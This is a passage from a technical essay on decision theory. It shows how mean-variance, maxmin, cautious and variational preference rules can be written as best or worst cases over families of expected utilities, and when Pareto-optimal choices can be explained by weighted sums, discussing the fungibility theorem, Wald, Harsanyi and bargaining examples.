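This is the factor that earlier gave the change in score from raising a payoff, and it is negative for payoffs above μ + 1/(2λ). For the gamble on 0 or 120, the factors are 2.2 and −0.2, so the altered "probabilities" are 1.1 and −0.1. The reweighted mean is −12, and adding the penalty of 36 gives a score of 24. The negative "probability" makes no sense as a probability, and it explains why the agent ranks this gamble below the one on 0 or 100. If we allow only factors of zero or more, the worst-case factors are again 2 and 0, and the score is 25. The repaired rule that discards excess payoffs gives the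 same score, because it is equivalent to ruling out negative probabilities.

Mean minus variance is therefore both a best case over utilities and a worst case over probabilities. These descriptions are compatible because the first comes from varying the probabilities of fixed payoffs, and the second from varying the payoffs in fixed states.

### Coin flips and portfolios

The two forms explain why a mean-variance agent dislikes coin flips between gambles but likes diversified portfolios. When the agent scores two gambles separately, it uses the c that gives each one the highest score. It must use a single c for a coin flip between them, so the flip scores at most the average of the two. A portfolio of the two scores at least the average, because the agent scores each holding separately under the reweighting that is worst for it, but scores the portfolio under a single reweighting.

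A sure 25 and the 0-or-100 gamble both score 25. A fair coin flip between them scores about 23.44. A half share in each pays 12.5 or 62.5 and scores 31.25.

Chew and colleagues treat an agent's attitude to risk and its attitude to randomising as separate aspects of preference. They note that under rank-dependent rules, an agent is risk-averse if and only if it dislikes randomising between equally good lotteries, but other quadratic rules allow a risk-averse agent to like it. The agent who multiplies the expected scores on two goals, for example, likes coin flips. Options with scores of 12 and 1, or 1 and 12, each have a product of 12, while a coin flip between them has an expected score of 6.5 on each goal and a product of 42.25.

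The product rule also belongs to a family. If the expected scores are a and b, ranking by ab is the same as ranking by its square root, and

√(ab) = the minimum over t > 0 of ½(ta + b/t).

Each value of t gives one weighted sum of the two goals, so the product rule ranks options by their worst weighted sum.

Experiments have not settled whether liking or disliking randomising is more common. Chew and colleagues report that Coombs and Huang (1976) found people were not indifferent to randomising in 45% of cases. Of those cases, 59% showed a liking for it and 41% a dislike. This matters for game theory because the usual proof that an equilibrium exists requires players who do not dislike randomising.

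### Local utility functions

A rule can have tangents without being convex or concave in probabilities, provided that it is smooth. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, used this to show that much of the standard analysis does not need independence. Near any lottery L, a smooth rule behaves like the expectation of a local utility function u_L. Shifting a small probability ε from payoff x to payoff y changes the score by about

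ε(u_L(y) − u_L(x)).

For mean minus variance, the local utility function at a lottery with mean μ is x − λ(x − μ)², apart from a constant, which is the member of the family with c = μ. For the risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, the slope of the local utility function at x is twice the chance of getting more than x.

Machina's approach lets us check a rule one local function at a time. An agent respects dominance if all the local functions are increasing, and is averse to risk in general if and only if all of them are concave. The mean-variance functions are all concave, but they are not increasing everywhere.

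Local functions also show how an agent's risk aversion changes between lotteries. Machina proposed that people become more risk-averse as their lotteries get better, which fits the Allais choices, where a better shared prize makes people more cautious. Under mean minus variance, an agent instead becomes less risk-averse as the mean rises. For λ = 0.01, the risk aversion −u″/u′ of the local function at a payoff of 50 is 0.04 when the mean is 25, 0.02 when it is 50 and about 0.013 when it is 75. This fall in risk aversion causes the reversal in the earlier independence test.

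For a convex rule, each tangent never rises above the score. Without convexity, a tangent at the lottery L only helps to compare lotteries close to L. A rule that jumps, such as the median, has no tangent at the jump.

### The most cautious of several utilities

A person may be unsure what a gamble is worth to her. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, describe someone who considers an equal chance of $0 or $10,000. She finds any value between $3,500 and $4,500 plausible, but when asked what she would pay, she names at most $3,500. In their model, the agent has a set W of increasing utility functions and scores a lottery by its lowest certainty equivalent:

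V(L) = the minimum over u in W of u⁻¹(E[u(x)]).

(If W is infinite, there may be no lowest value, and the formula uses the greatest lower bound.) Under every function in W, a sure 3,000 is worth exactly 3,000, so caution lowers the scores of risky options only. An earlier model by Fabio Maccheroni takes the minimum of the expected utilities themselves, so caution also affects sure amounts. That model does not produce a special attraction to certainty.

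Two functions are enough to produce the common-ratio effect, which the risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p² cannot do. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use −exp(−0.0002x) and x⁰·⁸. The certainty equivalents are:

| Lottery | Exponential | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

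The agent takes the sure 3,000 in the first pair and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second. Neither function alone would lead to both choices, because in both pairs the exponential one ranks the 3,000 option higher and the power one ranks the 4,000 option higher.

The key axiom is negative certainty independence, which David Dillenberger introduced in 2010. It says that if a lottery L is at least as good as a sure amount x, then mixing L with any third lottery is at least as good as mixing x with that lottery in the same proportion. The independence axiom also requires that a sure amount which beats a lottery still beats it after mixing. Negative certainty independence does not, so a sure amount can lose its appeal when it becomes part of a gamble. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that a continuous score of this form represents preferences over monetary lotteries if and only if those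 preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, favour more money, and satisfy negative certainty independence.

The cautious agent never dislikes randomising between equally good lotteries. Suppose L and M are both as good as a sure x. By the axiom, a coin flip between L and M is at least as good as one between x and M, which is at least as good as x. Mean minus variance violates the axiom because it ranks a coin flip between a sure 25 and the 0-or-100 gamble below either. The risk-weighted rule satisfies it only when r(p) = p. If all the functions in W are concave, the cautious agent also likes diversified portfolios.

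A large set W can produce the same choices as a single utility function. Adding a function that is less risk-averse than one already in the set changes nothing, because it never gives the lowest value. For example, if W contains only powers of money with exponents between 0 and 1, and there is a lowest exponent, the function with that exponent determines every choice and the agent maximises expected utility. Neither function in the table is redundant, because the power function is more risk-averse below 1,000 and the exponential function is more risk-averse above it.

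Cautious expected utility can also complete a ranking with gaps. Suppose an agent ranks one lottery above another only when every function in a set agrees, as in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's representation. Whenever it cannot rank a sure amount against a lottery, it chooses the sure amount. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that exactly one complete ranking follows from this policy, the cautious one with the same set of functions. An observer who sees only the completed ranking can't tell whether the agent began with gaps.

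Stecher's experiments cast doubt on the idea that people are especially attracted to certainty, but Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite a series of other experiments, including Conlisk's, in which Allais-type violations became much rarer when neither option was certain. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) later applies the same idea to loss aversion and to the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. It attributes both, along with the certainty effect, to caution about which utility function to use, and the published version (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) presents this as a unified explanation.

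### The worst of several probabilities

An agent can also be unsure of the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn containing 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn has a winning colour.

| Winning colours | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
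|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. The first requires the chance of black to be below 1/3. The second requires the chance of yellow to be below 1/3, since the combined chance of red and yellow must be below 2/3. The combined chance of black and yellow would then be below 2/3, but the urn fixes it at exactly 2/3.

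Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed in 1989 that such an agent has one utility function u and a set C of probability distributions, and scores each option by its lowest expected utility:

V(f) = the minimum over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, each of the four bets has a score equal to its lowest chance of winning, shown in the table. These scores match the common preferences.

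Two axioms distinguish the theory from expected utility. Uncertainty aversion means that mixing two equally good options never makes the agent worse off. Certainty independence is the independence axiom restricted to cases where the option mixed with each of the other two is constant, with the same prospects in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that the closed and convex set C is then unique, unless the agent is indifferent between all options.

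Suppose that utility equals money and a gamble pays 100 if some event happens and 0 otherwise. The agent knows only that the chance of the event is between ¼ and ¾. The gamble's worst-case expected utility is 25, so the agent finds it as good as a sure 25. If a fair coin decides whether the agent gets one of these options or a sure 0, the worst-case expected utility is 12.5 for either option. With a sure 100 in place of the 0, it is 62.5 for either option. The agent is still indifferent in both cases, whereas the mean-variance agent came to prefer one option each time.

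The third option matters when it can act as a hedge. The opposite bet, which pays 100 if the event does not happen, also scores 25. A fair coin flip between the two bets gives a 50% chance of 100 whether or not the event happens, so it scores 50. A flip between the sure 25 and the opposite bet still scores 25. Mixing each of the tied options with the same bet breaks the tie, so independence fails.

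This maxmin agent treats the uncertain event just as a risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² treats a fair coin. Both value a gamble on 0 or 100 at 25, and a gamble on 50 or 100 at 62.5. Both put a weight of ¾ on the worse outcome, the risk-weighted agent despite knowing that the chance is ½, and the maxmin agent because it doesn't know the chance and assumes the worst one. Their values differ if a second fair coin decides between the gamble on 0 or 100 and a sure 100. The maxmin agent values this at 62.5, the same as the gamble on 50 or 100, but the risk-weighted agent values it at only 56.25.

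Considering only the worst distribution can seem too pessimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes rules that average the lowest and highest expected utility, and others that combine the lowest with the expected utility under the agent's best estimate. Suppose the best estimate gives black and yellow a chance of 1/3 each, and the agent has confidence q in that estimate. The second kind of rule then values the bet on black at q/3. If q is below 1, it still ranks the bet on red above the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow above the bet on red or yellow.

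### Penalties for unlikely probabilities

Maxmin gives every distribution in the set equal standing and ignores all others. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, allow degrees of plausibility. The agent scores an option by

V(f) = the minimum over P of E_P[u(f)] + c(P),

where c(P) is a penalty that is higher for less plausible distributions. If c is 0 inside a set and infinite outside it, the rule is maxmin. If c is the quadratic penalty derived above and utility equals money, the rule is the repaired version of mean minus variance. The unrepaired rule does not qualify, because its worst case may need negative probabilities.

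The penalty requires a weaker axiom than certainty independence. Replacing one sure amount with another in a mixture never reverses a preference, but changing the mixture's proportions can. Under the repaired rule with λ = 0.01, the 0-or-100 gamble ties with a sure 25. If we halve the stakes, a gamble on 0 or 50 scores 18.75 and beats a sure 12.5. A maxmin agent whose utility equals money, if indifferent between the first pair, would also be indifferent between the second.

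The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a different penalty, for decision-makers who fear that their model of the economy is wrong. In these multiplier preferences, the penalty is a positive constant θ times the average of w ln w, where w is again the factor that multiplies each probability. The worst case then makes w proportional to exp(−x/θ), and the minimum is

−θ ln E[exp(−x/θ)].

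This is the certainty equivalent of an agent with exponential utility and κ = 1/θ. With θ = 50, the worst case for the fifty-fifty gamble on 0 or 100 lowers the chance of 100 to about 12%. Adding the penalty of about 16.4 to the reweighted mean of about 11.9 gives a score of 28.3, the same as the exponential agent's value earlier.

Multiplier preferences over lotteries with known probabilities are therefore both a worst case over many distributions and an expected utility with fixed weights. So the answer on (b) can still be yes for a rule written as a minimum over a family. The exponential agent and the mean-variance agent both add a penalty to a reweighted mean, but only the exponential agent's penalty yields a single utility function.

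### Coherent risk measures and the extra variable

Finance researchers also arrived at the maxmin formula, starting from conditions on measures of risk. In 1999, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath introduced the four conditions for coherence that Acerbi later applied to averages of quantiles. They showed that, with finitely many states, a risk measure meets these conditions if and only if it is the largest expected loss over some set of probability distributions, which they called generalised scenarios. Minimising such a measure is the same as maxmin with utility equal to money.

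The score is a minimum of weighted sums, without penalties, because holding two lotteries together is worth at least as much as the two separately, and multiplying payoffs multiplies the value by the same factor. The weights are not negative because higher payoffs never lower the value, and they sum to one because adding a sure amount changes the value by exactly that amount. Mean minus variance meets the condition on sure amounts, but higher payoffs can lower its value, and its penalty means that multiplying payoffs does not always multiply the value by the same factor.

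For a tail average T(α), the set contains every reweighting that multiplies no probability by more than 1/α. For the average over the worst three quarters of the 0-or-100 gamble, this cap is 4/3. The worst case raises the chance of 0 from ½ to ⅔, which gives 33.3, as before.

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found in 2000 that a tail average is also a best case over utilities. Their formula, restated for payoffs instead of losses, is

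T(α) = the maximum over c of E[c − max(c − x, 0)/α].

For a smooth distribution, raising c by one unit adds 1 to the expression and subtracts the chance that the outcome falls below c, divided by α. These cancel when that chance is α, so the best c is the α-quantile. For the 0-or-100 gamble and α = ¾, the expression equals c/3 for c from 0 to 100 and falls beyond that, so the maximum is again 33.3.

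The formula makes tail averages practical for choosing portfolios. Changing the portfolio can change which cases count as the worst, but the formula lets an investor search for the portfolio and c together, without first identifying those cases. With a finite list of scenarios and linear limits on her holdings, this search is a linear programme, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently even when it is large.

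The investor who scores a portfolio by three quarters of its mean plus one quarter of its average over the worst 5% of cases can use one extra variable too. For a fixed c, her utility function is

¾x + ¼c − 5 × max(c − x, 0).

An extra dollar is worth 5.75 below c and 0.75 above it. If c were the same for every portfolio, she would maximise an ordinary expected utility. But she sets c at the 5% quantile of the portfolio she is scoring, so c changes with each portfolio.

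### The family as the objective

The answer to (a) is yes for all these agents, and the objective is the maximum or minimum over the whole family of expected utilities. A single expected utility from the family may not be enough to reproduce the agent's choices, because the one that is highest or lowest can change from option to option.

Rewriting a rule this way lets an agent use methods designed for expected utility, as in the search for a portfolio and c, and lets us derive the agent's attitudes from the members of the family. For example, if all the members of a best-case family are increasing, the agent respects dominance.

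But we learn little about a rule from knowing that it has such a family. Any smooth score that is convex in probabilities is the best case of its own tangents, so we learn only that the agent never likes randomising between equally good lotteries. To get more specific predictions, we have to specify the family in advance. Once we know λ, the mean-variance family has only one free number, c, so a few choices can refute it, whereas an unspecified set of utility functions can fit far more patterns of choice.

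Under a best-case rule, a single member can always explain a choice, because the chosen option is the best one for the member that sets its score, but under a worst-case rule the chosen option may not be the best for any member. For example, the maxmin agent chooses a sure 30 over both the bet on the event and the bet against it, although at every chance of the event between ¼ and ¾ at least one of the bets has an expected payoff of 50 or more.

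## Finding the weights behind one choice and testing them on the next

The most general argument for a single objective applies whatever formula the agent's rule uses. Suppose an agent cares about several things. Its choices are Pareto optimal if it never picks an option when another would give it more of one of those things and no less of the rest. If the agent can also leave a choice to a coin flip, every Pareto optimal choice maximises some weighted sum of those things. This gives us weights for one menu at a time, so we still have to check whether the weights behind one choice predict the next.

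### The fungibility theorem

The LessWrong user Nisan states the result in *A fungibility theorem* and credits it to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong. The agent chooses from a set of policies, where a policy is a plan for every situation the agent may meet. It has a finite list of values, and vᵢ(p) is the expected amount of the i-th value under policy p. One value might be the agent's own welfare and another the survival of human civilisation. The policies must satisfy a convexity property: for any policies p and q and any α between 0 and 1, some policy r has

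vᵢ(r) = αvᵢ(p) + (1 − α)vᵢ(q) for every i.

Tossing a biased coin that picks p with chance α, and q otherwise, gives such a policy. Under these conditions, if p is Pareto optimal, then p maximises c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ for some weights c₁, …, cₙ, none negative and not all zero.

To prove this, we treat each policy's scores as a point with one coordinate for each value. Let S be the set of attainable points. S contains the straight line between any two of its points, by the convexity property. Let Q be the set of all points that beat p's point on every coordinate. Q is also convex, and it shares no point with S because p is Pareto optimal. The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a flat boundary between two such sets (a line if there are two values, a plane if there are three). So there are weights, not all zero, and a constant k such that the weighted sum of the coordinates is at most k on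 S and at least k on Q.

No weight can be negative, because we could then raise the matching coordinate of a point in Q until the point's weighted sum fell below k. Points in Q come as close as we like to p's point, so p's sum is at least k. Since p's point is also in S, its sum is exactly k, and no attainable policy has a higher sum.

Nisan (2013), in *Proof of fungibility theorem*, gives a longer version of this argument and notes that the list of values must be finite. A Pareto optimum also may not exist. For example, an agent who can reach any score below 10, but not 10 itself, can always do better. If the set of attainable points is closed and bounded, at least one Pareto optimum exists.

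Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. A commenter imagined an agent with ten values and three options. Option A scores 100 on the first value and 0 on each of the other nine, B scores 99.99 on the first and 50 on each of the others, and C scores 99.98 and 45. Only C is not Pareto optimal, because B beats it on every value, but most people would rather have C than A. Some weights select A, but only if the first value has at least 5,000 times the combined weight of the other nine.

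The theorem's proof still works if a mixture of two options scores at least their average on every value. It therefore applies to an investor who cares about return and safety, measured as minus the variance, and who can split money between two gambles, because the variance of the resulting portfolio is never more than the average of their variances. Choosing between the gambles by coin flip doesn't meet the condition when their means differ, because the difference adds variance.

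So if she splits her money between a sure 25 and the 0-or-100 gamble, and cannot raise the portfolio's mean without raising its variance, her portfolio maximises mean minus λ times variance for some λ. If she puts a share s in the gamble, the implied λ is 0.005/s, which is 0.01 when she puts in half and 0.02 when she puts in a quarter.

### What Wald and Harsanyi assume

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem has almost the same proof, with possible states of the world in place of values. *Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018) presents a version with finitely many states and actions. A decision rule assigns an action to each observation, perhaps at random, and its risk in a state is its expected loss there. A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk at least as low in every state and lower in some. Every admissible rule minimises some weighted sum of its risks across the states. Scaled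 to add up to one, the weights are probabilities, and the agent chooses as if they were its prior beliefs.

Some of these probabilities may have to be zero. The commenter jessicata showed this with a forecaster who states a probability p that a coin will land heads. The forecaster loses (1 − p)² on heads and p² on tails. Always stating 0 is admissible, since no other forecast does as well on tails. But a forecaster who gave heads any positive probability would minimise expected loss by stating a number above 0. The post had claimed the probabilities could always be positive, and abramdemski accepted the correction.

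The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem assumes that each person in a society maximises an expected utility, that society's ranking of lotteries also satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. Society's expected utility then depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. Since all of these are linear in probabilities, society's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities, plus a constant. If society also prefers whatever everyone prefers, we can choose weights that are not negative.

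Harsanyi's weights are the same on every menu only because he assumes that society satisfies independence. Nisan and Wald do not assume that the agent ranks all lotteries by an expected utility, and their theorems provide weights only for the menu in front of the agent. None of the three theorems determines how large the weights should be. As abramdemski notes, Harsanyi's does not even require society to give people equal weight.

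### When one member of a family explains a choice

Rules that equal the best case over a family of expected utilities, such as mean minus variance, allow a similar result without coin flips. Let V(L) be the highest expected utility that any function in the family gives to lottery L. Suppose the agent picks L, and u is the function that sets L's score. For any other lottery M on the menu,

E_M[u] ≤ V(M) ≤ V(L) = E_L[u].

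The first inequality holds because V(M) is the highest value any member gives to M, and the second holds because the agent picked L. So u also ranks L first, and the agent chooses as a single expected-utility maximiser would.

A function that explains one choice may fail to predict the next. A mean-variance agent with λ = 0.01 prefers a fifty-fifty gamble on 0 or 100 to a sure 24. Maximising the expected value of x − 0.01(x − 50)², where 50 is the gamble's mean, leads to the same choice. Suppose the agent is then offered a sure 68 or a fifty-fifty gamble on 50 or 100. It gives the gamble a score of 68.75 and takes it. The earlier function gives the gamble an expected value of 62.5 and the sure 68 a value of about 64.8, so it wrongly predicts that the agent will take the sure 68.

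Under a worst-case rule, V(M) is the lowest value any member gives to M, which reverses the first inequality. The function that sets L's score may therefore rank M higher. If the family is finite and the menu includes every coin flip between its options, we can use separation again. Each option is a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities under the different members. If k is the highest worst case on the menu, no option exceeds k on every coordinate, so a flat boundary separates the options from the points that exceed k on every coordinate. This boundary gives each member a non-negative weight, and when the weights are scaled to add up to one, every option has a weighted sum of at most k. The agent's choice has at least k on each coordinate, so its weighted sum is k and no option has a higher one. The choice is therefore the best option under a weighted average of the family's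 members, though not necessarily under any single member.

For example, the maxmin agent who chose a sure 30 over a bet on an event and a bet against it would rather flip a fair coin to choose between the two bets, if allowed. Flipping the coin is best for someone who thinks the event has a probability of ½.

### Testing the weights on a second menu

The agent with two goals discussed earlier maximises the product of its expected scores, x and y. On menu A it can have any scores that add up to 10, and it picks (5, 5). On menu B the scores must satisfy x + 4y = 16, and it picks (8, 2). The weights behind a choice are those that keep the weighted sum of the scores constant along the edge of the menu at the chosen point. Raising x by a small amount raises the product by y times that amount, and raising y raises it by x times that amount, so the implied weights at (x, y) are in the ratio y:x.

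| Menu | Product rule picks | Implied weights | Weights fixed at 1:1 | Weights fixed at 1:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x + y = 10 | (5, 5) | 1:1 | every point ties | (0, 10) |
| B: x + 4y = 16 | (8, 2) | 1:4 | (16, 0) | every point ties |

An observer who inferred weights of 1:1 from menu A would expect the agent to pick (16, 0) from menu B and abandon its second goal. Those weights also don't single out (5, 5) on menu A, since every point on the edge has the same sum. In a comment on *Complete Class*, jessicata pointed out that a weighted sum can rationalise a Pareto optimal outcome without being the procedure that generated it.

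For groups, Diffractor highlights the proof in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* because it lets us work out each person's weight from the outcome alone. If the group has only a few separate options, though, the outcome determines only a range of weights. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* imagined two people pooling their money to buy one lottery ticket. Ticket b has an expected utility of 0.66 for one of them, say Ann, and 1.24 for the other, Ben. Ticket c has 0.64 for Ann and 1.86 for Ben. Ticket c has the higher weighted sum whenever Ann's weight is less than 31 times Ben's.

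The commenter suggested also finding the range for a second menu and taking weights from the overlap. This is the right test for two menus, since one set of weights can explain both choices only if the ranges overlap. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that he had in mind bargaining rules whose weights change with the available outcomes. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. Suppose that without a ticket Ann would have 0.635 and Ben would have 1. Ticket b then gives them gains of 0.025 and 0.24, and c gives 0.005 and 0.86. The products are 0.0060 for b and 0.0043 for c, so they buy b, which requires weights of at least 31:1 in Ann's favour. If having no ticket were worth 0 to both, they would buy c, so the implied weights change even though the tickets are the same.

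A single person can bargain with herself in this way. In *Respecting your local preferences*, one part of a person wants to save the world and has two thirds of the power, while another part wants to play video games and has one third. There are five worlds, and in world i the person spends a share pᵢ of her time pressing a button that helps save the world. She maximises

(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)² × (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅),

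or equivalently its cube root. The best plan is to play games all the time in worlds 1 and 2, and to press the button all the time in the other three. The implied weights are 1:3, so giving up all her playing time in a world is worthwhile if it adds more than 3 to the world-saving total. If we remove world 5, the implied weights become 1:2, and she spends a sixth of her time in world 2 pressing the button. Nothing about world 2 has changed, and the formula still squares one total and multiplies it by the other.

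Dai also objected that the weights don't help us choose in such cases. To obtain them, we first find the attainable outcomes and use the bargaining rule to pick one. We then read off the weights at that outcome and give them to an expected-utility maximiser, which recomputes the answer we already had. The reply was that the theorem shows only that a weighted sum can reproduce the choice, not that anyone should use one to make it.

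### Choosing one policy for all menus

Dai generalised his objection by treating a decision procedure as a function from menus to choices. Even if every choice is Pareto optimal, different menus may need different weights, and then no single weighted sum reproduces the procedure. Another commenter made the same point about the theorem's logical form. The theorem guarantees that each Pareto optimum has weights, but those weights can differ from one optimum to another.

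Nisan replied that an agent can treat all its future menus as one. If it has a prior over the menus it may face, each procedure has an expected score on each goal. A procedure that is Pareto optimal on every menu may not be Pareto optimal by these expected scores. Suppose menus A and B are equally likely. The product rule chooses (5, 5) from A and (8, 2) from B, which averages (6.5, 3.5). Choosing (0, 10) from A and (16, 0) from B averages (8, 5), which is better for both goals. Maximising a weighted sum with fixed weights anywhere between 1:1 and 1:4 gives this second policy.

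Dai replied that the agent can apply its own procedure to the choice of policy. An agent who compares policies by the product of their average scores also chooses (8, 5), with a product of 40 instead of 22.75. But the implied weights then depend on the prior. If menu A has a 90% chance, the product is highest at average scores of (5.3, 5.3), which implies weights of 1:1. If menu B has a 90% chance, it is highest at (9.2, 2.3), which implies 1:4.

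Dai argued that Pareto optimality alone gives even an agent with one prior no reason to switch to computing expected utilities, because a procedure can be Pareto optimal without computing them. Nisan later added to the post that the weighted sums that improve on an agent's present policy depend heavily on its beliefs, and that it is unclear whether the agent should use its current or earlier beliefs. The reply therefore provides fixed weights for an agent that has one prior and can commit to a policy in advance. These weights reflect the agent's expectations about its menus as well as its values.

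*Geometric UDT* (2025) develops a rule much like the one in Dai's rejoinder. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and calculates how much each policy would gain under each hypothesis, compared with updating its beliefs as evidence arrives. It chooses in advance the policy whose gains have the largest product.

When a policy serves several agents with different beliefs, the weights it gives them change over time, even if the policy is Pareto optimal and chosen in advance. abramdemski describes a result by Andrew Critch in which each agent's weight changes according to Bayes' rule. Suppose two partners start with equal weights, and one gives rain a probability of 80% while the other gives it 20%. If it rains, their weights become 4:1. Both accept this beforehand because each expects to win the implicit bet. This change can at least be predicted from the original policy.

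*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) derives fixed utilities differently. It considers an agent whose choice depends only on the list of lotteries available. The agent must select a successor, which will face a menu drawn at random from a known distribution. The agent is reflectively stable if, whenever some candidate would bring about the same outcomes as the agent itself on every menu, the agent's selection leads to the same overall lottery as picking that candidate. The paper proves that only expected-utility maximisers are stable in this sense. The proof constructs two selection problems that present the agent with the same list of lotteries but require different selections for stability.

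The product agent is not stable. When menus A and B are equally likely, it chooses a replacement that averages (8, 5) over one that would act as it does and average (6.5, 3.5). That choice better serves the agent's own goals, so the theorem counts against the product rule only if a good rule should also lead an agent to choose a replacement that follows it.

### Options that no weights select

The fungibility theorem depends on coin flips. Suppose a menu contains only (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), with no coin flips between them. No other option is at least as good as (4, 4) on both goals, so (4, 4) is Pareto optimal. With weights that add up to one, its weighted sum is always 4, while the better of the other two has a sum of at least 5, so no weights select (4, 4). Researchers in optimisation call such a point unsupported. The product rule picks it because its product is 16 and the other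 two have products of 0. Even the weakest reading of the claim, (c), therefore fails for weighted sums of these two goals.

If the agent may flip a fair coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the flip gives it expected scores of (5, 5), though it never receives 5 on both goals. The option (4, 4) is then no longer Pareto optimal in expected scores. An agent that maximises the product of the expected scores values the flip at 25 and takes it, while one that maximises the expected product of the scores values the flip at 0 and takes (4, 4). The second agent maximises expected utility with the fixed utility function xy, even though no weighted sum of x and y explains its choice. It has one objective in sense (b) if the weights may apply to whole outcomes, but not if they must apply to the two goals.

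A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* gave a case where accepting the flip would be fatal. Someone with f units of food and w units of water, up to 1,000 of each, survives for 0.001f + 0.001w + min(f, w) days. She can choose 1,000 units of one resource and none of the other, or 100 of each. Any weighted sum of food and water favours 1,000 of one, which keeps her alive for a day, over 100 of each, which keeps her alive for just over 100 days. A coin flip between the two large supplies gives her 500 of each in expectation, but she dies after a day whichever way it lands.

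Nisan replied that food and water are not values in the theorem's sense. The agent must want to maximise the expected amount of each value whenever its options have the same expected amounts of the others. The person in the example doesn't, because food is useful to her only in outcomes where she also has water. The commenter accepted this and asked whether what people ordinarily think of as separate values, such as their own happiness and everyone's average happiness, meet the condition. In another reply, someone doubted that they do.

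An agent with only one goal can still reject an option with a higher average payoff in every state if it cares about risk. In abramdemski's illustration of Wald's theorem, three actions pay (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two possible states. Whatever probabilities the states have, (2, 2) never has the highest expected payoff. A coin flip between the other two actions averages 5.5 in each state, so abramdemski considers it better than (2, 2) whatever the state. But the flip leaves the agent with either 1 or 10, so an agent that maximises its worst-case payoff prefers the sure 2. A risk-weighted agent that squares the probability of getting the higher payoff values the flip at 3.25. It would take the flip over a sure 2 but not over a sure 4, although 4 is also below 5.5.

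Wald's theorem compares risks by their expectation within each state, so it already assumes that the agent treats coin flips as an expected-utility maximiser would. abramdemski sketches a way to remove this assumption by making the coin part of the world, so that heads and tails divide each state in two. The flip then pays 1 in two of the four states, so it no longer beats a sure 2 in every state. The sketch also uses a theorem by Marcus Pivato on separable preferences, under which the agent can evaluate what happens in one state without regard to the others. An agent who cares about a gamble's minimum or spread does not evaluate states separately, so it need not accept this step.

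An agent may also care about the coin toss itself. A parent with one sweet left and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child. Nisan excludes such values by assuming that the agent has a source of chance that doesn't affect anything it values. In reply to a reader, Nisan agreed that the theorem does not apply to values that depend on probabilities, as in risk aversion or thrill-seeking.

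### Constraints as weights

Some agents put a limit on risk instead of a price. Suppose an investor maximises her mean return subject to at most a 5% chance of loss. Both the mean and the chance of loss are linear in probabilities, so if she can randomise, the separation argument applies. Her choice maximises

mean − m × (chance of loss)

for some m of zero or more, as long as the menu also has options with less than a 5% chance of loss. In optimisation, m is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the best attainable mean would rise if the limit were slightly looser. In the table, she can choose a sure 10, a risky option, or any coin flip between them.

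| Risky option | What she chooses | m per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 30, 10% chance of loss | half the chance of each: mean 20, 5% | 2 |
| Mean 90, 10% chance of loss | half the chance of each: mean 50, 5% | 8 |
| Mean 30, 4% chance of loss | the risky option: mean 30, 4% | 0 |

The limit stays at 5%, but the weight on avoiding losses changes from 2 to 8 to 0 as the menu changes. If she kept the weight at 2, the risky option with a mean of 90 would score 70, against 10 for the sure option, so she would take the risky option outright and accept a 10% chance of loss.

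*Necessity of Auctions for Redistributive Optimality* (2023) gives a similar result for groups of people who each have private information. Every Pareto optimal mechanism maximises some social welfare function among mechanisms where nobody gains by misreporting, nobody would rather stay out, and the budget balances. That function can differ from one optimal mechanism to another.

If the investor can't randomise between options, there may be no m that matches her choice. Suppose she can choose a sure 10, an option with a mean of 12 and a 5% chance of loss, or an option with a mean of 30 and a 6% chance of loss, and she picks the 12. For a weighted sum to rank the 12 above the sure 10, m can be at most 0.4 per percentage point, but to rank it above the 30, m must be at least 18. If she could randomise, she would do better to take the 30 with probability 5/6 and the sure 10 otherwise, which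 gives a mean of about 26.7 and a 5% chance of loss.

The constrained rule also violates independence. The investor prefers a sure 10 to the option with a mean of 30 and a 6% chance of loss, because 6% exceeds her limit. If we mix each option fifty-fifty with a sure 0, the riskier mixture has only a 3% chance of loss, which she can accept. She then prefers it, because its mean is 15 and the other mixture's is 5. No expected utility permits this reversal, so a fixed weight on the chance of loss cannot replace her limit on every menu.

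## Moving the attitude to risk into the outcomes

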